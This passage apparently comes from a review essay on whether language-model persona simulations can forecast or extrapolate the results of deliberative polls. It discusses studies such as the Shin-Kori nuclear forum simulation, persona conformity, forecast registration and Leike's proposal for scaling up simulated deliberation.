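The debates described so far did not remind agents which side they had started on. Jang and colleagues also ran the policy debates with one line added to the first prompt, naming the side the agent had chosen in the survey. Without that line, 40 to 49 percent of agents changed sides, depending on the model, compared with between 0 and 15 percent when it was included.

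The line had its effect through what the agents said afterward. In a separate test, each GPT-6-sol agent argued for an assigned side in its opening statement, and none later switched sides. When the researchers hid an agent's own statements before asking for its opinion, 47 percent of agents switched. Hiding an ally's statements made no difference.

A researcher can make half the agents change their minds, or almost none, by adding or deleting a sentence. Neither version is obviously right. Real participants remember their initial opinions, which favors including the sentence, but many change their minds anyway.

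In the Shin-Kori simulation, the equivalent line gave each agent its respondent's real first answer. This improved the results a good deal, raising final support for resuming to between 51 and 54 percent in five models and to 43 percent in DeepSeek. For GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini, the remaining difference from the panel could be chance. But the agents were mostly following that line. When it contradicted the answer an agent had given after reading the summaries, the agent ended on the side named in the line at least 88 percent of the time. The balance between the two sides of the real panel hardly changed, so repeating people's first answers was bound to come close to the panel's final result.

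People who began undecided are a harder test, because their agents got no such line. If every other agent kept its assigned side, the final totals imply that 18 to 48 percent of the undecided agents chose resuming, depending on the model. According to Isozaki, most of the real undecided participants chose it.

### A plant with another name

A model's training data may also include information about the poll it is supposed to simulate. When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and several place names.

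Disguising the case brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, and three moved further away, which suggests that knowledge of the real case did not cause the mismatch. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45 to 19 percent, and Claude Haiku's from 37 to 20 percent. Even before the agents had read anything, the new name lowered GPT-6-luna's support from about 70 to 43 percent.

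For these models, the plant's real name evidently pushed answers toward resuming construction. The models may have memorized the poll's result, or the name may have led them to draw on years of Korean commentary about the plant. Either way, a simulation tested on a famous old poll may look better than it would on a new question. The test may also understate the problem, because the disguised summaries kept the construction costs and a well-known earthquake, from which the models could still have recognized the plant.

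### Limits of the Shin-Kori test

The simulated forum was a poor substitute for the real one. The agents read two summaries of a few sentences each (about 340 Korean characters) and had no experts to question. Perhaps a fuller briefing would have moved them toward resuming. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and the choice of points in such short texts could easily favor one side. They also turned off the models' ability to reason through a problem before answering, and several of the six models were small and inexpensive.

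Five facts are very little to know about a person, and richer profiles can help, at least with stable opinions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers built agents from long interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This shows that a model can represent what someone thinks now, but predicting what she would think after a weekend of argument is a different skill.

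The Shin-Kori committee released individual records only for the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare totals but could not check whether the right agents changed their minds. The comparison also covers only one human poll on one question. All six models were given the same summaries and the same panel, so they are not independent tests of simulation.

### Starting opinions on other issues

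The models' starting opinions were also wrong on topics other than nuclear power. Jang and colleagues had the models answer eight questions from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate as 640 Korean personas, each with a written life story. Averaged over the questions, the models' answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the population's. For example, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent of Koreans. Only 11 percent chose tax breaks for families over cash, compared with 56 percent of Koreans.

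The real respondents had answered questions with more than two options, which the researchers reduced to two. The gap was about as large when GPT-6-sol's personas answered the original questionnaire, so reducing the options doesn't explain it.

The personas also failed to reproduce differences between demographic groups. The models got the direction of the difference right in 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons, no better than guessing. The Shin-Kori agents did far better, perhaps because nuclear power divides Koreans by party and the agents' profiles included a party.

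Personas from the same demographic group were too alike. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of top priorities 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two of GPT-6-sol's personas with the same traits did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. If personas who share a background also share their opinions, a simulated deliberation will lack the unusual views that real people bring to it.

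Adding life stories to basic demographic facts made little difference. GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the population's with no persona, 30 points with demographic facts, and 31 points with life stories as well. Leike hoped that a page or two about each person would let a model represent them. The result is discouraging for his plan but not conclusive, because his pages were to describe real people's politics and moral convictions, while these profiles described invented people.

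### Simulated groups agree too much

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated conversations with a much larger set of human ones. They recruited 2,832 Americans online and put them in 708 groups of four to discuss one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Each participant first rated the statement privately on a six-point scale and gave reasons. In each of three rounds, they wrote a short post and then chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group. At the end, they privately rated the statement again.

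The researchers then made a "digital twin" of each participant, a persona agent given the person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and opening post. The twins therefore started with far more accurate information than the Shin-Kori agents. In one test, a twin predicted the person's next message in the real conversation. In another, four twins held the whole discussion themselves.

When the twins talked among themselves, their opinions converged much more than the human groups' did. Luskin and colleagues found that disagreement within small groups hardly fell in 21 deliberative polls. A policymaker who relied on such a simulation could greatly overestimate how much the public would agree after talking.

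After Chuang and colleagues trained models further on human conversations, the positions in the twins' messages matched people's better, and groups converged by more realistic amounts. Individual twins still changed their opinions differently from people. These results are the best support so far for Leike's idea of training on recorded deliberation, which Jang and colleagues did not try. However, the conversations were short and held in pairs, without a briefing or experts. Chuang and colleagues also kept only groups in which all four members finished and stayed on topic, so the training data comes from unusually diligent participants.

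Proma and colleagues found a similar tendency to conform. They used data on 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or fuel, seen other people's ratings, and then had the chance to revise their own. They gave these people's demographic and personality profiles to 12 openly available models and put the models through the same steps. In 11 of the 12, the simulated participants' revisions followed the ratings they saw more closely than the real people's did, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. The models were good at one social task, choosing which people a participant would want to hear more from.

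A group of agents can converge without influencing one another if every member drifts toward the model's preferred answer. This could reconcile the finding that agents conform too much with the behavior of Jang and colleagues' agents, which ended up in nearly the same place without hearing anyone. Proma and colleagues' measure of conformity doesn't fully exclude this explanation. It correlates how far a person's first rating was from the others' average with how much the person then changed. Someone who starts at an extreme and drifts back to the middle will therefore appear to follow the group, even if the group had no effect. Running sealed monologues on the same data would show how much of the conformity comes from the group's influence.

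### Predicting individual changes of mind

Simulating a discussion involves many steps, any of which might fail. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested one of these steps in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and gave their opinion again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to predict each person's second answer from a profile of the person, their first answer and the comments they had read.

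The predictions were accurate on average. Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, and their average signed error was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Predictions for individuals were less accurate. They were typically off by 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model (0.16 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale), which is about as far as the average participant moves during an entire deliberative poll. These errors largely canceled out between people, and some also canceled out between topics.

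The models also changed people's answers too often and by too little. Real participants usually kept their first opinion but sometimes changed it a lot. The wording of the question influenced some models too much. Gemini 3 Flash lowered support for a basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favored it, but by only 0.05 points when the statement opposed it. Real support fell by about 0.4 points with either wording.

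None of the models could predict which comments a given participant would find most convincing. This is partly because participants disagreed so much about the comments that no general sense of what makes a good argument would have predicted individual rankings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on whether particular arguments change people's minds, and also found only slight agreement between the models' judgments and human ones.

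The accuracy of the simulations depended most on accurate starting opinions. When the models had to guess a person's first answer from the profile, all six produced too few strong opinions and then got the second answers wrong too. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy as long as the models were given the first answer. Smets and Isernia's analysis of EuroPolis supports the same conclusion.

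A researcher can supply real first answers by running an ordinary survey, which is much cheaper than a deliberative poll. In later rounds, though, each agent starts from the opinion the model gave it in the previous round. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up this way, which they call "simulation drift". They tested only one round, so nobody knows how fast this would happen.

Pohl and colleagues' results also differ from Jang and colleagues'. Both studies gave agents a real person's first opinion, but Pohl and colleagues' agents changed it more often than people do, while Jang and colleagues' agents almost always kept it. The format may explain the difference. A move from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as a change on a five-point scale but doesn't show up in a choice between resuming and halting. Agents may also treat being told "You support" one side as an instruction, and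 a rating in a profile as information. DeliberationBench avoided these problems by measuring how real people changed their minds after talking with a model, so it couldn't show whether a model can stand in for them.

### Using simulations to find arguments

Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments and perspectives rather than to predict opinions. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. Organizers could check a draft briefing against the collected arguments for points it left out.

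It's unclear how well the lists would represent the public's reasons. Jang and colleagues had survey data on what Koreans think but not on why, so they couldn't check whether the agents had missed arguments that matter to real people. This is a serious worry because the personas were so similar. An organizer could test the idea at little cost by running the simulation before a real deliberative poll, then searching the transcripts of the human discussions for arguments no agent had made.

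## What would a simulation have to show before it could claim to extrapolate?

A simulated debate can turn up useful arguments even if its agents finish with the wrong opinions, but accuracy matters once somebody wants to act on those opinions. That person could claim that the simulation forecasts what a real panel would conclude. They could also claim that it extrapolates, meaning that it shows what people would think under conditions no panel can reach, such as a century of study or Arbital's condition that people know everything the AI knows.

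Nobody can convene the panel needed to check an extrapolation, so the case for it has to start from something people can check. The obvious candidate is a good record of forecasting deliberative polls, because organizers can check a forecast by holding the poll.

### From forecasting to extrapolation

To get from a good forecasting record to the extrapolation claim, an argument needs at least five premises:

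1. Simulated panels reach the same conclusions as real ones.
2. They do so because the agents respond to information and arguments as the people they represent would.
3. Real deliberation moves people toward their full-consideration attitudes.
4. Longer and better-informed deliberation would move them further the same way.
5. The agents would still respond as those people would in deliberations far longer than any that humans have held.

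If all five are true, a long simulated deliberation should end closer to people's reflective views than a real weekend does.

Researchers can test directly whether simulated and real panels agree, but it is harder to establish that they agree for the same reasons. The model might be reproducing a published result from its training data, or it might moderate every opinion and match the real panel on that issue by coincidence. Experiments can rule out these explanations one at a time.

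Research on human deliberation gives only indirect evidence of whether it brings people closer to the opinions they would hold after full consideration. If a weekend of discussion moves people away from those opinions on some issue, a perfect simulation of that weekend will reproduce the error, and simulating a longer discussion may increase it.

The assumption that more deliberation continues the same trend can be partly tested. Suppose support for rent control rises from 0.40 to 0.55 over a weekend because participants learn how quickly rents have risen. With another month of study, they might learn how landlords respond to controls, and support might fall back to 0.45. A simulation that continued the weekend's trend would have predicted a further rise. Organizers could look for such reversals by randomly assigning people to deliberate for a day, a weekend or several months.

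The last premise is about deliberations that no human has taken part in, so evidence from human deliberations can't test it directly. That evidence can only show whether the agents become less accurate as real deliberations get longer.

### Registering forecasts in advance

A fair test of the forecasting claim needs polls with unpublished results, because all six models in the Shin-Kori simulation could recall the real panel's verdict when asked. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held more than 150 polls, according to Hewitt and colleagues. These are useful for developing a method, but many of the results may be in the models' training data.

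Before a new poll begins, researchers would have to commit to the model, the prompts, the number of runs and the rule for combining them, and publish their forecasts. Otherwise they could try several versions and report the one that came closest. A single sentence in the prompt made a large difference in the Korean policy debates, so the choice of version could easily decide the result.

Economics already has an example of such a test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plans for studies, mostly randomized trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web. The table gives errors for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers, with effects measured in standard deviations.

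| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The model's forecasts had almost 50 percent less error than a forecast of no effect. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true result about 80 percent of the time. This is a good reason to think language models can forecast how people will respond to things that haven't happened yet, although deliberative polls may be harder to predict than economics experiments.

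Vivalt's models predicted the results directly, without simulating the participants. A test of simulated deliberation should therefore include a direct forecast, in which the same model reads the briefing and the questionnaire and predicts the average answers. If that forecast is as accurate as a simulation of several hundred agents arguing in groups, simulating the arguments did not improve the prediction.

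The test would need many polls as well as many questions. Proposals in the same poll share participants, experts and a briefing, so researchers should average the errors within each poll before averaging across polls, as Vivalt does with papers. The test should also include some issues that are likely to produce large shifts, and researchers would have to choose these by features they can see beforehand, such as how little publicity an issue has had. Scoring only the issues on which opinion moved would reward anyone who always predicts a big change.

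### Scoring starting opinions, direction, size and spread

A simulation can get close to the right answer by accident, as Qwen briefly did in the Shin-Kori simulation after a very inaccurate start. Researchers should therefore score starting opinions separately from changes in opinion. They could also run each simulation twice, once with the model's guesses about people's starting opinions and once with their real ones.

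A single score for change isn't enough either. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built personas from the 526 people who attended America in One Room in 2019. The personas answered questions, read a balanced briefing and answered again. Five of the questions measured hostility to the opposing party, for example by asking whether its supporters think clearly. The table shows changes on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the distance from the real participants' change.

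| | Change in hostility | Distance from real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| A forecast of no change | 0 | 0.21 |

Claude, Gemini and Llama got the direction right but predicted a change five to seven times too large, while GPT-5.1 got the direction wrong. DeepSeek came closest because its personas hardly responded to the briefing, and a forecast of no change would have been slightly closer. Ranking the models only by how close they came would put the least responsive one first. An organizer might prefer a model that reliably gets the direction right, since a few real polls could show how much to shrink its predicted changes.

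The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because their personas only read a briefing, while the real participants also spent a weekend with people who disagreed with them. When Wali and Tayyab added messages from other agents, GPT-5.1 came closer to the human result, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 times to 18 times.

A simulation also needs a separate score for how well it predicts the spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation. In DeliberationBench, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale after the AI conversations, while in the original polls it had fallen by 0.13. A simulation with the same fault could predict the average well and still mislead a government about how divided the public would be.

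### Controls without interaction

To find out why the agents' opinions change, researchers could add one part of the event at a time. Agents would first answer the questions twice with nothing in between, then after reading the briefing, then after a private monologue, and finally after a discussion. If the agents respond to one another as people do, the forecast should be more accurate after the discussion than after the monologue. Organizers could randomly assign some real participants to the same conditions to measure how much of the change in people's opinions happens even without discussion.

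An irrelevant text is another useful control. Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party. That is more than three times the change in real people after a weekend of deliberation. Wali and Tayyab were studying what triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, but the result also shows that personas can appear to reconsider their politics after reading text unrelated to politics.

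### The Shin-Kori forum as a worked example

How accurate a simulation appears depends a lot on the choice of poll and score. In the Shin-Kori poll, for example, 59.3 percent of participants who had taken a side wanted to resume building the reactors when the three-day forum opened, compared with 59.2 percent when it closed, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 0.1 points.

The six simulations in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* ended their debates 15.0, 14.2, 10.1, 28.6, 22.3 and 16.2 points below the panel's final figure, an average error of 17.7 points. The table compares this with other forecasts of the same result.

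| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| No change from the opening of the forum | 0.1 |
| No change from the panel's first survey | 2.2 |
| Agents given their respondents' real first answers, after debate | 8.2 |
| Agents after monologue | 15.3 |
| Agents after reading, before any debate | 15.8 |
| Agents after debate | 17.7 |

The debates made the forecasts slightly worse on average. Three models' forecasts moved toward the panel's final figure during the debates and three moved away. The monologues produced slightly better forecasts than the debates.

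The top row has an unfair advantage because it uses a survey of the real panel taken just before the forum, which the simulations were not given. Most of the simulations were already far from the panel when their debates began. Scoring only the change during the debates reduces the simulations' average error to 9.3 points. That is still much worse than a forecast of no change, but it means about half of the original error did not come from the debates.

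A poll with almost no net change also favors a forecast of no change, because any prediction of movement is bound to do worse, however sensible the reasons for it. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, support for more low-skilled visas rose from 25 to 50 percent. A forecast of no change would have missed by 25 points and lost to a method with an average error of 17.7 points.

Even at Shin-Kori, the result depends on how the researchers count undecided participants. The percentages above leave them out, though they made up more than a third of the panel at the start and hardly any of it by the end. If undecided counts as a third answer, a forecast of no change from the first survey misplaces about 33 percent of the panel. All six simulations do better, misplacing between 13 and 29 percent.

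But another simple forecast does far better. Predicting that all the undecided people would take a side, in the same proportions as everyone else, would have put only about 4 percent of the panel in the wrong place. This rule is easy to think of after seeing the result, so researchers would have to register their simple forecasts in advance, along with the simulations.

### The limit of attainable accuracy

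No forecast can predict every poll exactly, because a second panel on the same question would give a different result. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, each panel has 200 members, and members of the same small group have slightly more similar views than members of different groups. Two such panels would differ by about 5.2 points on average. Even a forecast that exactly matched the average of all possible panels would miss any one of them by about 3.7 points. A forecaster who knows the panel's first answers could do somewhat better, because those answers show part of how the panel differs from the public.

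A simulation that typically missed by 4 points would therefore be close to perfect, and would predict a panel's result better than a second panel could. Vivalt allows for this kind of chance by subtracting the square of each result's standard error from the squared forecast error:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − result)² − (standard error)²]

Suppose a simulation predicts a rise of 6 points, the panel rises by 10 and the standard error is 3. The squared error is 16, and subtracting the squared standard error, 9, gives an adjusted error of 7. This adjustment can make the error on a single issue negative, so it is only useful when averaged over many issues.

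Panels also disagree because their organizers choose different experts and write different briefings. To measure this, an independent team should repeat a few of the polls in the test, using its own experts and briefings and a fresh sample from the same population. If the two panels usually differ by 10 points on a certain kind of issue, a simulation that misses by 10 points is about as good as another panel. Such differences would also be a warning about extrapolation, since they suggest what Yudkowsky called spread.

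### Leike's hope of scaling up

Leike hoped that developers could eventually go beyond imitating the people they had recorded by having a model use extra computing time to play a smarter and more thoughtful version of a participant. In the long run, he imagined replacing each simulated participant with an AI far more intelligent than the person but closely aligned with them. Aligning AI with a society would then reduce to aligning one AI with one person.

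He thought it would be seriously difficult to make simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values. More education tends to change people's values, so a much wiser version of someone who kept exactly her present values may not resemble anyone she could become. The plan also leaves the problem of extrapolation unsolved, because an AI that deliberates on a farmer's behalf still has to work out what the farmer would conclude if he understood as much as the AI does.

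Leike wanted developers to keep checking some of the results against real people, to stop the simulation from going off course. This requires the model to represent actual people, who can then deliberate on the same question. The checks are a sensible safeguard for forecasts, but they don't extend to the smarter participants. If the enhanced farmer and the real one disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the enhanced farmer understood something the real one missed or the model misrepresented him.

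### Supporting human judgment

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) want simulations "to support rather than replace human judgment". They suggest using simulations to train facilitators and advise officials who have no time to convene a panel. They call fully replacing human deliberation with AI an "anti-democratic shortcut" because decision-makers would have to defer blindly to a computer program.

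Training a facilitator doesn't require a forecast, only simulated participants who interrupt, wander off the subject and take offense in roughly the way people do. But an official with three days to decide on a quarantine and no real panel to consult will probably treat the simulated opinions as a prediction, whatever the instructions say, so testing should come before any use for emergency advice. Rountree and Gastil propose comparing simulated shifts in opinion with real ones, and checking that the agents' factual judgments don't change when only the emotional appeals do. However, they leave that work to future research and argue for the uses because they consider the prospects promising.

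A more basic objection is that taking part in public decisions has value apart from the quality of the decisions. People disagree deeply about values and some have much more power than others, so they need fair and open procedures to settle their differences. Someone who argues against a power plant and loses has had a chance to persuade her neighbors, which she doesn't get if a model correctly predicts that she would have lost. Leike concedes much of this, listing as a major drawback of his plan that people don't really take part and must rely on technology most of them don't understand.

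The objection is about who should decide, so it would still apply if the extrapolation claim were true. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not be entitled to pass laws. The objection is less persuasive for the millions of small decisions about what a chatbot should say, because the public doesn't take part in those now and a simulated panel would mostly replace the judgment of a company's employees. It also gives little reason not to publish a forecast, as long as people remain free to ignore the forecast.

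### Could anyone check a longer deliberation?

Researchers could start with lengths that humans can manage, developing a simulation on one-day events and then testing it on weekend events and on assemblies that meet for months. If it stayed equally accurate as the deliberations got longer, there would be some reason to trust it for deliberations slightly longer than those tested. If its errors grew, as Pohl and colleagues' idea of simulation drift would predict, there would be reason not to extrapolate further. Extrapolating from months to a century would still be a leap, and assemblies differ from weekend events in more than length.

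Researchers could also test a long simulation by running it many times, changing the order of the arguments, the briefing and the makeup of the groups. If the simulated public kept reaching different opinions, there would be no single conclusion to report. Agreement between the runs would be less conclusive, because the agents might be returning to the model's default opinion.

Historical changes in opinion are an imperfect test of a simulation because they result from wars, prosperity and political struggle as well as reflection. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1900, have its personas deliberate about votes for women, and compare their conclusions with what people came to believe later. But a mismatch wouldn't show that the simulation was wrong about what people in 1900 would have concluded after careful thought.

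Finally, researchers could show real people the conclusion of a long simulated deliberation, with the reasons for it, and ask whether they accept it. A capable model can probably write a persuasive case for a bad conclusion, so this check needs a control, like the absurd rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment. The model would write an equally careful case for the opposite conclusion, and researchers would randomly assign people to read one of the two. If both cases persuaded about as many readers, the readers' agreement would show only that the model writes well. If the case for the simulation's conclusion persuaded many more, that would be evidence for the conclusion, though a bias shared by the readers and the model could have the same effect. The method works only for arguments that people today can follow, and Yudkowsky expected that they could not follow the most distant results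 of extrapolation.
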